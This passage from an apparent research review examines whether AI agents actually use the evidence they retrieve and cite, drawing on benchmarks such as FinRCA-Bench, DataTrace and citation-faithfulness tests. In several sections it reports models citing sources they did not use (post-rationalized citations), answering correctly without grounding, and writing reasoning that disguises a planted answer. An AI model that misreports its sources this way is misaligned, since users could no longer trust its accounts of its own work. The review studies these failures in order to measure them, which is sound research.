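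The benchmark also can't show whether agents cite what they read. Its scoring protocol mentions citation recall over the same atoms, but the published results don't include it.

### Changing only the search

Ghawate (2026), in *FinRCA-Bench*, held the model fixed and changed the search. In the benchmark's accounting task, a company's records don't match its bank statement, and the system must choose one of 15 causes, such as an invoice the company paid twice, or say that nothing is wrong. The benchmark has 2,250 synthetic cases, with records spread over 14 linked tables.

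Because software planted each fault, the records that establish its cause are known. These records form the case's "evidence contract". A stricter version adds conditions that the evidence must meet, including that some records be absent. If a payment never reached the bank, for example, the lack of a matching bank transaction is part of the evidence.

Both versions of the system used GPT-5.6 Sol with the same instructions. The first version gave the model the 40 records closest in meaning to the case description. The second followed links stored in the company's systems, for example from an invoice to the row that allocates a payment to it, and from there to the payment. The first version retrieved 0.8% of the required records on average, and the model diagnosed 9 of 439 cases correctly. The second retrieved 78% of the required records, and the model diagnosed 318 cases (72%) correctly.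 The second version also needed only about half as many records.

Similarity search fails so badly because a record can be essential without resembling the question. For example, an allocation row is needed to connect an invoice to a payment, but it shares almost no text with either. The model did flag missing evidence when it used similarity search, answering "insufficient evidence" in 428 cases.

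This is strong evidence that search can determine whether the system succeeds, but the size of the improvement depends on a weak baseline. The baseline similarity search couldn't match keywords or filter records by table or date. On a separate set of 416 cases, a simpler method that also used exact links between records found 69% of the required records, against 79% for the full method, so most of the gain in recall comes from using links at all. The system also isn't an agent in the full sense, because a fixed program does the searching and the model can't request another record.

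A conventional machine-learning classifier was better than a language model at naming the cause, getting 95% of the cases right. A set of hand-written database rules got 85%. Ghawate designed both around the benchmark's own list of faults, which gave them an advantage. But the classifier gives no supporting records, so an accountant couldn't check its diagnosis.

### What the 95-to-15 ratio means

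Ghawate then sorted the results of the link-based system by whether the search had met the evidence contract. (Nine more cases ended in technical failures.)

| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Search met the contract | 64 | 15 |
| Search didn't meet the contract | 254 | 95 |

Retrieval failures outnumber reasoning failures by 95 to 15, and Ghawate concludes that most of the remaining problems lie outside the reasoning model. But the search met the contract in only 79 of these cases, so there were far fewer opportunities for a reasoning failure. The difference in error rates is much smaller than the ratio suggests, since the model was wrong 19% of the time when the search met the contract and 27% of the time when it didn't.

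Of the 95 failures, 69 involve just three types of fault: a conflicting change to a vendor's details, a bank transaction missing from the company's records, and a payment matched to the wrong bank transaction. The system never diagnosed any of these faults correctly. Its search rules excluded some of the necessary links, and it couldn't reach a missing record by following links.

Among the other fault types, the model was right in 254 of 280 cases (91%) where the search didn't meet the contract, and in 64 of 79 (81%) where it did. This suggests that missing records were decisive for three kinds of fault but mostly harmless for the rest. It doesn't mean that missing evidence helps, because the two groups may differ in difficulty.

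One reason is that the contract is strict. The search returned every required record in 159 cases but met the full contract in only 80. At least 71 of the cases in the table's bottom row therefore had all the required records but failed some other condition. Ghawate offers further explanations for the 254 correct answers, including redundant evidence and shortcuts that the model took from partial patterns. Distinguishing between these explanations would require removing records until the model can no longer answer, which the study didn't do.

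Ghawate arranges the different standards in a four-level "evidence ladder", scoring each level separately.

| Level | What it requires | Link-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The diagnosis is correct | 72.4% |
| Access | The search returned every required record | 36.4% |
| Sufficiency | The evidence returned with the answer meets the strict contract | 5.7% |
| Support | The cited records support the written explanation | Not measured |

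The search met the strict contract in 18.3% of cases, so it only partly explains the drop to 5.7%. The model cited only records that were in its context, but it left out most of the records it should have cited. In 71% of cases, it gave the right diagnosis with wrong or incomplete evidence. Some of this is the citation failure that Buchmann and Gurevych describe.

### Correct answers without the listed evidence

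Other agents also answer correctly without retrieving what they should need. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) tests agents that search a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. One agent answered 39.3% of the questions correctly, but it had retrieved the correct answer for only 35.7% of all the questions. At least 9.2% of its correct answers must therefore have come from somewhere else, most likely the model's memory. This check wouldn't work for calculated answers, which don't have to appear in any source.

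Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, count such answers by checking which records the agent inspected. The agent investigates a fault in a data pipeline, a chain of tables in which each is calculated from earlier ones. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of 124 million dollars instead of 127 million, with no error message. The cause is a table of exchange rates that supplies the previous day's rates, which makes the converted payments wrong and then the revenue. Because software injects the fault, both the cause and a path of evidence leading to it are known, here the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue table.

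Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer a "lucky guess" if the agent inspected less than half of this path. For example, an agent that names the exchange-rate table after opening only one of the three tables has made a lucky guess. If it had opened all three, its answer would count as a grounded diagnosis.

Seven models each attempted 64 tasks twice, for 896 runs in all. They found the correct cause in 431 runs, but 75 of those answers (17%) were lucky guesses. GPT-5.6-Sol did best, with 69% correct and 59% both correct and grounded. Lucky guesses made up between 15% and 23% of each model's correct answers, and the share wasn't clearly lower for stronger models.

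All 75 lucky guesses came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. When a number was wrong without any warning, none of the 105 correct answers was a lucky guess. When the fault in an earlier pilot was a renamed column, the error message named the column, and GPT-5 identified the cause every time although it inspected only 37% of the path on average.

Calling this a lucky guess seems unfair to the agent, since the error message is evidence too. In *MemDerive*'s terms, the message may belong to a second witness that the benchmark doesn't recognize. In another experiment, Kwok and colleagues hid the logs and replaced the specific symptom with a general description. GPT-5-mini then made no lucky guesses, down from 15% of runs, but its accuracy also fell from 35% to 10%. With only 20 runs in each condition the figures are rough, but the model had evidently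 been relying on the clue. (In at least 7 of the 64 main tasks, an agent could also follow a shortest route from the symptom to the cause and still inspect less than half of the accepted path.)

An agent that passes the threshold may not have used the evidence either. In a pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers replaced each needed record with an access-denied notice when the agent first opened it. The diagnosis changed in only 2 of the 17 cases that had counted as grounded. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere or not needed the record.

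### Evidence that agents read and still get wrong

DataTrace also has some of the clearest examples of bad reasoning. Gemini-3.5-Flash inspected 84% of the accepted evidence on average but found the cause in 20% of its runs. GPT-5.6-Sol inspected 82% and found the cause in 69%. These averages have the same weakness as PowerBench's. A separate test, which uses ten incidents based on real users' faulty database queries, avoids it. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each inspected the complete path in all 20 of their runs, but GPT-5 still named the wrong cause in 30% of them and GPT-5-mini in 55%.

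Agents can also neglect evidence that is easy to get. In DataTrace's default setup, they almost never opened the incident tracker, where users had described the problem. When the instructions mentioned the tracker and required the agent to trace the fault upstream, GPT-5-mini opened it every time and its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. The agent could already get the evidence and reason from it, but had chosen poorly where to look.

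*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) examines an extreme case in which an agent searches and then answers without opening any documents. Forcing the agent to read first raised accuracy by 15–20 percentage points on questions where this happened and by 3–9 points over whole test sets. The study also found that more reasoning effort alone doesn't guarantee that an agent inspects its evidence.

Training can change how often an agent bases its answers on evidence. Kwok and colleagues rewarded an open model with 30 billion parameters both for correct diagnoses and for inspecting the evidence path. The share of its correct answers that were grounded in evidence rose from 84% to 95%, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 37%. Training the same model to imitate examples of good investigations had the opposite effect, and more than half of its correct answers were then lucky guesses.

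### Why the benchmarks locate the bottleneck differently

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. PowerBench requires long, exact calculations under a time limit, so there are many chances to make a mistake after finding the evidence. In FinRCA-Bench, the model chooses one of sixteen labels. It can often choose the right one from part of the evidence, but it can't go back for a record that the search missed. In DataTrace, the agents can explore a pipeline freely and usually reach much of the evidence, so the remaining task is to identify the faulty part.

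The rules for classifying failures matter just as much. Ghawate counts a wrong answer as a reasoning failure only if the search met the evidence contract. Wang and colleagues infer reasoning failures from high average recall. In PowerBench, Kimi-K3's 68% recall counts as abundant evidence. In FinRCA-Bench, link-based search recovered 78% of the required records but met the contract in fewer than one case in five. If PowerBench used Ghawate's rule, many of Kimi-K3's failures would probably count as retrieval failures.

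The classification also depends on what the log records. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) studies an agent that lists the facts it still has to establish. If it ticks off a fact too early, this appears in the log and the researchers count a reasoning error. The comparison agent keeps no such list, so when it answers too early, they generally attribute the failure to the missing passage. An agent with a more detailed log can therefore appear to reason worse. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) offers a way to check such classifications. It plants a known failure in a trace, such as outdated evidence at a particular search step, and tests whether a diagnostic method identifies the right stage and step.

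Even if every failure were classified perfectly, the main cause would still differ between models. *DiagChain* (2026) tests agents on reconstructing cyberattacks from records and identifies the earliest stage at which each part of the reconstruction fails. Smaller models mostly failed by leaving out relevant evidence they had seen, while larger ones more often used the evidence but put the events in the wrong order.

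*Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found a similar shift on school mathematics problems. Misusing or misreporting a tool's output accounted for only 1–3% of the errors made by two models that could call tools, but for 66–74% of the errors that remained when the researchers guaranteed correct calculations. Part of that increase is automatic, because removing other errors raises the share of those left. Still, a developer who fixes the most common failure shouldn't expect all the answers it affected to become correct.

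The most informative tests change one thing and run the model again. *MemTrace* (2026) did this with 13 memory systems, using questions they had answered incorrectly even though the search had reached the needed evidence. When the model was given that evidence directly, 80–84% of the answers became correct for every system. So in most of these cases, the answering model could do the reasoning, but not from the material the memory system had given it.

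## Why do agents ignore or misread evidence they have retrieved?

As the *MemTrace* result shows, an agent can fail in several ways between finding a record and answering from it. It may never open the page, take the figure from a neighboring record, answer from memory, or copy a number wrongly. These failures often look the same in a trace, but researchers can sometimes distinguish them with a controlled experiment.

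### Stopping at the search snippet

Some agents answer from search snippets without opening a page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal, giving 8 August 2026 as the date. The model ran one search, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

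To separate reading from memory, the study uses 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the tested models. They include athletes' transfers, quarterly revenues and changes to drug labels. A model that gives the new value can't have memorized it and probably read it somewhere, although some changes can be guessed. Without search, Luna got 24 of 103 open questions right. But an outdated answer can come either from memory or from an old article in the search results, as in the PayPal case.

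The researchers first tested Luna with its normal web search. They then gave Luna and six configurations of open models a fixed menu of ten search results for each fact, which always included the page with the current value. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of episodes with its normal search and in 9.9% with the fixed menu. The facts were almost the same in both tests, so how much an agent reads depends on its search tool as well as on the model.

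With the fixed menu, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. The cited page contradicted 6.4% of the snippet-only answers and 2.3% of the answers that cited an opened page. (The study calls such citations "unfaithful", but in this report's terms they are incorrect.) These figures compare traces, and the two groups differ in more than whether the model opened a page. For example, the weakest model, qwen3-8b, opened no page in 76.0% of its episodes, so the snippet-only group contains a large share of its answers.

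A smaller experiment gives causal evidence. It used 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. With the search menu, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 14, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt, it endorsed none. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 of 47 with the menu and 1 of 50 with the page. Putting the page in the prompt also removed the other nine search results, so the experiment doesn't prove that opening the page would have been enough. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* comes closer to testing that, because it forced agents to read before answering.

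Qwen3-8b endorsed 16 of 49 outdated claims with the menu, 8 of 49 with the correct page, and only 1 of 50 with no evidence, which simple recall can't explain. In 33 of the 47 sports menus in the main analysis, at least one snippet mentioned the old club, and a player's own page usually names former clubs too. The model may have treated any mention of the old club as confirmation of the outdated claim.

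The risk of relying on snippets depends on the subject. The snippets contained the current value for 45 of 50 finance facts but only 5 of 62 drug-label facts. A snippet is often enough for one published figure, but a calculation needs several. If each of four values independently had a 90% chance of appearing in a snippet, all four would appear only 66% of the time. The agent would also need their units and periods, which a snippet may cut off.

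### Confusing similar records

A company's annual reports look much alike, and so do a government's. In *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering*, Choe, Kim and Jung trace many search errors in company filings to this near-duplicate text. The software company Seekr studied whether similar records also cause errors after a search succeeds. Sugue (2026) reports the study's results on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*.

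| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The first and second rows use the same questions and the same correct statement, so if the decline between them is real, the added statements caused it. The decline is small, with Llama losing eight correct answers out of 76 and Qwen losing four out of 74. Even if none of Qwen's answers changed from wrong to right, a standard significance test gives p = 0.125, so its decline could easily be chance. Llama's decline is more convincing. The drop in the third row is much larger, but most of it comes from the search selecting the wrong record.

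The design also doesn't show why the extra statements did harm, because they made the context both more confusing and longer. A fourth condition with equally long, unrelated documents would separate these two effects. Seekr attributes the errors to confusion because it traced which source shaped each answer, but Sugue's article doesn't explain how the tracing works.

Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Seekr also has a commercial interest in the result, since its *Source tracing* documentation describes a product feature that traces retrieved text to its place in the original document. This interest is no reason to dismiss the finding, which fits the Point72 error described earlier, where GPT-6 Astra reported the holding of one member firm instead of the group's. An independent replication on current models would be stronger evidence than either the finding or that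 error.

### Losing a fact in a long context

Unrelated text can also do harm. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote one risk disclosure for each of twelve US companies, such as a debt limit that the company was close to breaching. They placed each disclosure in a condensed company filing and measured how much it changed a model's investment judgment, compared with neutral paragraphs of the same length. They then padded the context with unrelated accounting and legal prose, from 2,000 tokens up to 128,000.

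In a 2,000-token context, the disclosure made a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters 3.2 percentage points more likely to recommend selling. At 32,000 tokens and beyond, it had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph. Yet when Liu and Liu asked directly about the disclosure at 128,000 tokens, the model recalled its details for all twelve companies. The model could still find the evidence when asked, but no longer used it to make recommendations.

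This is strong causal evidence about judgments, but it may not apply to calculations. A question about revenue growth names the figures needed to answer it, so it is more like Liu and Liu's direct question than their request for a judgment. The result seems more relevant to evidence that the question doesn't name. In the example of Vera's trips, a memo that counts Meleth as domestic changes the answer, but nothing in the question indicates that the agent should look for such a memo.

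Liu and Liu also tested remedies. Longer reasoning didn't restore the disclosure's influence, and repeating the paragraph word for word near the end helped little. A short structured restatement of the relevant facts, placed just before the decision, raised the effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points. That is more than twice the effect in the short context, so the restatement may have made the model overreact.

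In an agent's context, the question comes first and retrieved text accumulates after it. *Retrieved but Not Read* tested repeating the full prompt after each opened page, which fixed 41 of 157 failed attempts to spot the outdated line in a list of facts.

The closest experiment on calculated values is *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026). Its agents answer 158 multiple-choice questions by running a water-chemistry simulator, whose reports can reach 846,800 characters. The researchers re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls to establish what each agent had computed. When the output was displayed another way instead of being placed directly in the context, agents computed the correct value about as often but answered with it less often. The simulator had already written the correct value to two files, so better arithmetic wouldn't have helped these agents. Whether they answered correctly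 depended on which file they read.

### Recalling an answer instead of reading it

Language models memorize many published figures. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could recall exact economic and financial values from before their training cutoff, even when told to respect a historical cutoff. *NumLeak* (2026), whose main case is a widely used library of stock-market data, shows that a model asked for a number on a given date can also return a memorized value. An agent that looks up such a figure may therefore have two possible answers, the one in its context and the one it memorized.

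*Retrieved but Not Read* examined this competition inside three open models. It gave each model a list of facts that named an athlete's old club, with or without the current Wikipedia page, and estimated which club each layer of the network favored. When qwen3-8b failed despite having the page, the new club led early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final ones. In gemma-4-31b, the old club led throughout. So the page had some effect even in the failures, but too little to change the answer. These estimates are correlational, and because the prompt itself named the old club, they don't separate the influence of the model's memory from that of the misleading text.

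In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use "retrieval" to mean recall from the model's own memory, and the models in their experiment had no search tools or documents. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and trained it to associate each one with a particular wrong answer. They then let the model reason as usual and counted how often it gave that wrong answer. In a second manipulation, they added a false cue to the model's written reasoning, for example that a reliable expert favors option B. Each manipulation changed some answers in every model and subject tested.

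When the planted answer and the cue's answer were different and both wrong, R1-Llama-8B gave the planted answer in 38.1% of cases and the cue's answer in 37.8%. Sometimes a model also wrote out reasoning that led to the planted answer, so the trace would look like an ordinary derivation to a reader. This is the reasoning equivalent of post-rationalized citations.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) whose activity best predicted whether the model would give the planted answer. Restoring the original activity in the top 5% of heads brought back the correct answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. This is good causal evidence that memory can override reasoning, at least in this model.

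It is unclear how often this happens without a planted memory, because the researchers deliberately made the false memory strong. Questions about mathematics and logic were also less vulnerable than those about other subjects. A model can't recall the result of a calculation it has never seen, such as the average of 72 simulated readings in PowerBench. The risk is greatest for published figures and well-known ratios.

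Training can reduce the effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, lowered the share of planted answers in R1-Llama-8B from 38.1% to 26.2%. A version that also trains the model to forget memorized answers lowered it to 23.4%, so most of the reduction came from rewarding correct answers.

### Giving a figure without using the calculator

An agent can also read the right operands and then estimate the result without calling a calculator. *Doing Less with More* (2026) instructed models to use a tool for every arithmetic operation in a set of 1,000 equations, but Phi4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, never called one.

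Larger models may call a tool and then disregard its result. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), a mathematical solver gave agents a good solution to a joint planning problem, but some tended to work out their own instead. On task allocation, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 never adopted the solver's solution. Ignoring the solver isn't always a mistake, because its solution depends on the agent's description of the situation, which weaker models sometimes got wrong.

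*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) suggests that models may skip the tool because small multiplications seem easy, or to save calls and context, but it doesn't measure how often they do so. None of these studies has an agent retrieve figures from filings and cite them, so they don't give a rate for that setting. The rate would be fairly easy to measure from traces by counting the calculated figures in final answers that match no tool output. NumTrace avoids the problem by having the harness evaluate every formula.

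### Misreading or misreporting the right record

An agent can open the right record, rely on it, and still get the number wrong. A question in *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which uses scanned government documents, asks for the combined unemployment trust fund balance of the US states and territories in June 1945. The answer is in one table cell, where a faint 8 looks like a 6. Agents gave the incorrect answer $6,679,296,407.45 in 16 of 30 attempts and answered correctly in only 11.

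An agent that cited the cell would have pointed to the right place, but the citation might not have exposed the error, because a reader checking the scan might well misread the same digit. The only protection is to check the requested figure against others in the document. Here, receipts minus withdrawals give the correct balance, and so does the sum of the 51 separate accounts.

Models can also omit evidence that they are able to recognize. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a test of financial evidence in English, French and Greek, GPT-5.6 Luna recognized the right evidence in 97.3% of cases, but missed at least one required item in 29.0% of those cases when it had to extract the evidence itself. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B recognized the right evidence in 88.3% of cases and missed at least one required item in 88.7% of those.

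Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Beyond Alternative Text*, saw similar errors in a system that answers blind readers' questions about scientific papers. A large model prepares descriptions of a paper's figures and tables in advance, and a small model on the reader's laptop answers from the retrieved descriptions. One small model quoted evidence that a gravitational wave reached the Livingston detector before the Hanford detector, then reported the delay correctly but reversed the order.

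In one case, less evidence seemed to help. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer asked Apertus, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for the highest and lowest average scores by subject in a study of AI performance on physics tests. It answered wrongly from six retrieved records, and again when the search covered only the relevant figure. When given just two sentences, it correctly answered 85.2% for thermodynamics and 35.0% for laboratory skills.

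That is one answer from one model, and the other three models didn't improve. SmolLM2 was already right, LFM2.5 stayed wrong, and Qwen3.5 went from full to partial credit. The two sentences were also not just shorter than the records. They listed the subjects from highest to lowest, which left the model little to work out. A second such test, on the gravitational-wave paper, is inconclusive because its two-sentence text swapped the axes of a graph, so a model that repeated the text accurately would contradict the study's reference answer. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer call their observations descriptive rather than causal, which seems right. Liu and Liu's experiment is much better evidence that surrounding text can weaken the effect of a relevant passage.

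### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

Some of these problems shrink as models improve. Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less likely to give planted answers, although their largest had only 32 billion parameters. In Liu and Liu's experiment, greater capability seemed to delay the failure to longer inputs but not prevent it. A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters responded about as strongly to the disclosure at 128,000 tokens as the 9-billion-parameter model did at 2,000. But the disclosure's effect on the probability of default stated by Alibaba's commercial qwen3.8-max still fell from 6.1 percentage points at 2,000 tokens to 3.2 at 128,000.

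How often a model opens pages doesn't follow its size in the same way. With the same search results, gemma-4-31b opened no page in 64.6% of episodes, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b opened none in 7.9%. The one proprietary model in that study, Luna, is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The experiments on snippets, similar records, planted memories and long filings all leave out the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still uncertain how often those models make these mistakes. But Luna opened pages far more often when only the search setup changed, and developers can test the effect of such a change on any model they use.

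## How can we tell whether an agent used the sources it cites?

An agent can write the same sentence with the same citations whether it recalled a growth rate from memory or calculated it from the filings it cites. If the trace shows that the agent never opened a filing, and the search snippet didn't contain the figure either, we can rule out that the agent used that filing. But the trace can't show whether the answer depended on a filing the agent did open, so researchers test this by changing the sources and running the system again.

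Sometimes we can tell from a system's design, without running a test. In some systems, separate software looks for documents to cite only after the model has written its answer. Because of this order, Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. Tests are needed when the model writes its answer and citations together.

### Moving a citation with a few planted words

Wallat and colleagues derive two conditions for a faithful citation from their causal definition of faithfulness. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same one another way, such as from another document or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the model should still cite the same source if its answer doesn't change. A citation that fails either condition is suspect, though meeting both doesn't guarantee that it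 is faithful.

Their 2024 experiment tested the condition about irrelevant documents on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model received five Wikipedia passages for each question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked again. Adding those two words to a document doesn't make it evidence of which penguin is the biggest, so they counted a citation to it as post-rationalization.

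The old phrase came back in 63–70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it had earlier judged that document relevant but not cited it, 55% if it had already cited the document for something else, and 12% if the document was random.

The 57% is a rate for documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. The paper's abstract nonetheless presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document in addition to the original source. The researchers tested only this model, which is now more than two years old.

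Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still among its five passages.

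They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract the rate at which this happens:

- Attributable rate = share of claims that cite the passage with the planted words − share that cite it without them

The importance of the control depends on where the words are planted. If the passage was already in the context and the model hadn't cited it for that claim, removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model gives its original answer, so the control rate is practically zero. The model cited a passage swapped in from an unrelated question in only 17 of 7,625 cases when the passage contained no planted words.

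The control matters a great deal for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers picked these passages because they were cited, so without the planted words, 100% of them had a citation somewhere in the answer. With the planted words, 79–90% did, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization if there were no control. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim in question, the planted words changed the citation rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

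The missing control probably doesn't explain the original 57%, since that figure concerns passages the model hadn't cited before. The gap between the two studies more likely comes from their different models, prompts and citation rules.

### Does training for correct answers make citations more faithful?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) whose developers had trained them from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The table shows how often the planted words moved a citation to a passage that the model hadn't cited for that claim.

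| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The paper summarizes the base model's results on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That matches the results on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is one in 11 on QAMPARI and one in 34 on RAGTruth.

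None of the agents was clearly better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's *higher* rate on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is still possible. The result is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited. The researchers also switched off the agents' searches to give every model the same evidence. This greatly limits the result, since an agent that chooses its own sources might cite them differently.

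Khan and Bhuyan mention a competing explanation for a moved citation, which is that the model may just be following an instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the planted words. They haven't checked by hand how often this applies.

In the Joker case, the model may have read Ledger's name in the correct article both times and gone wrong only when it chose what to cite, or it may have answered from memory. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, and a model that answers entirely from memory passes as long as its citation doesn't change. So "one in seven" is the rate at which four planted words change a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It shows that the model chooses its citations partly by matching words.

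Matching words is a particular risk with financial figures, because a document often already contains the same number for a different quantity. In the growth example, the order backlog and the 2025 revenue are both 460, so nobody needs to plant a second 460.

### Removing, altering and isolating a source

A more direct approach is to change the evidence itself. For an agent that answers 15% from revenues of 400 and 460, the tests work like this:

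1. Run the agent on the original files and save its answer and citations.
2. Remove a cited record and ask again.
3. Put the record back with a different value and ask again, having first worked out what the new answer should be.
4. Delete everything except the cited records and ask again.

Suppose the tester changes the 2024 revenue from 400 to 368. The correct growth rate is now (460 − 368) / 368, or 25%. If the agent answers 25%, it almost certainly used the altered figure, because it could hardly have reached that number any other way. If it still answers 15%, its answer didn't depend on that row.

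The table shows what four agents would answer, assuming that each one works the same way in every run.

| How the agent gets 15% | What it cites | 2024 row removed | 2024 row changed to 368 | Only cited rows left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates from both rows | Both rows | No answer | 25% | 15% |
| Calculates from both rows | 2025 row only | No answer | 25% | No answer |
| Recalls the rate | Both rows | 15% | 15% | 15% |
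| Calculates, but takes 400 from a copy in the 2025 report | Both rows | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The tests expose the agent that cites only the 2025 row, because its answer depends on a record it didn't cite. But they can't distinguish the agent that recalls the rate from the one that reads a copy of the 2024 figure. Both cite a row they didn't use, although the one that reads the copy did calculate from the filings. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the row and its copy together. The agent that reads the copy then answers 25%, and the one that recalls the rate still answers 15%.

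Altering a value is usually more informative than removing it, because alteration leaves no gap for the agent to fill. An agent that finds a record missing may search for the value elsewhere or rely on memory, even if it used that record in its original calculation. An unchanged answer after removal therefore shows that the agent can answer without the record, but not that it originally did.

Changing a value can also reveal that the agent read the wrong row. If the tester changes only the backlog, from 460 to 480, the correct growth rate remains 15%. An agent that now answers 20% has been treating the backlog as revenue.

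### What can go wrong with an altered figure

Altering one figure in a document can make it conflict with the rest. If a tester changes a company's 2024 revenue from 400 to 368, the filing may still state that revenue rose 15% the following year, and the business segments may still add up to 400. An agent that detects the conflict and keeps its original answer of 15% has read the filing more carefully than one that calculates 25% from the altered figure, but the test would count it as having ignored the source. The tester therefore has to change every figure and sentence that depends on the altered one. With a well-known company, the model may also detect that the figure conflicts with its memory, so invented companies make cleaner tests.

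The change also has to affect the correct answer. Otherwise, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the agent used the source. If the tester changes 400 to 401, growth falls to 14.7%, which still rounds to 15%. The same thing happens with counts and comparisons. If Vera's trip to Halewick becomes a second trip to Lunmar, she still makes two trips abroad. An agent looking for the device that deviates most from normal has to read the runner-up's data too, but a small change to those data leaves the answer the same.

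Answers can also vary when the input stays the same. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, ran 500 questions from each of three datasets 50 times on three models, using settings that should always produce the same output. On average, 93–99% of the answers to a question were identical and 97–99.8% had the same meaning, depending on the model and dataset.

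That's little variation for one call on a fixed text, but an agent makes many calls. If each of 20 steps had a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole sequence would repeat only 82% of the time. A tester should run the unaltered task several times to see how much the answers vary. Predicting a specific number also helps, since random variation might change 15% to something else but is unlikely to produce exactly 25%.

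### What removal tests have found

These tests are older than today's agents. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) studied a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The classifier read a table of facts from Wikipedia and judged whether the table supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. One table gives the length of the album *Breakfast in America* as 46:06, which supports the claim that the album is 46 minutes long. If that row is removed, the classifier should answer "neither".

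When researchers deleted the relevant table rows, 76% of the classifier's "supported" judgments and 79% of its "contradicted" judgments failed to change to "neither". The classifier had apparently learned to judge claims partly by their wording. A version that never saw the tables still judged 60% of the standard test claims correctly, compared with 75% for the full version.

The researchers also altered tables so that the correct judgment flipped, while keeping each table consistent with itself. Accuracy on these claims was 44%, compared with 72% on the originals. Deleting rows without regard to their relevance produced wrong changes in only about 3–6% of cases, because most of the deleted rows didn't matter to the claim. A test that deletes records at random can therefore make a system look much better than it is, and this still applies to current language models, although they are very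 different from this classifier.

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) applied similar tests to two language models, Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2. Each model used five retrieved passages to answer questions that required combining facts from several articles. The researchers removed one passage, replaced it with an unhelpful one, or added a second copy of it. They preferred to choose a passage that the model said it had used and that was needed for the answer.

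| Condition | Qwen-3 8B, correct | GPT-5.2, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 58.5% | 69% |
| Target passage removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| Target passage replaced | 27% | 49% |
| Target passage duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |

The passages that the models named clearly mattered. For Qwen-3 8B, removing one of them lowered accuracy almost as much as removing all five, which left it at 22%. Replacing the passage lowered accuracy about as much as removing it, so the shorter prompt is probably not the main cause of the drop. GPT-5.2 still answered 48% of the questions correctly after the removal. The study didn't test GPT-5.2 without any passages, so it's unclear whether the model answered these questions from memory or from the other four passages.

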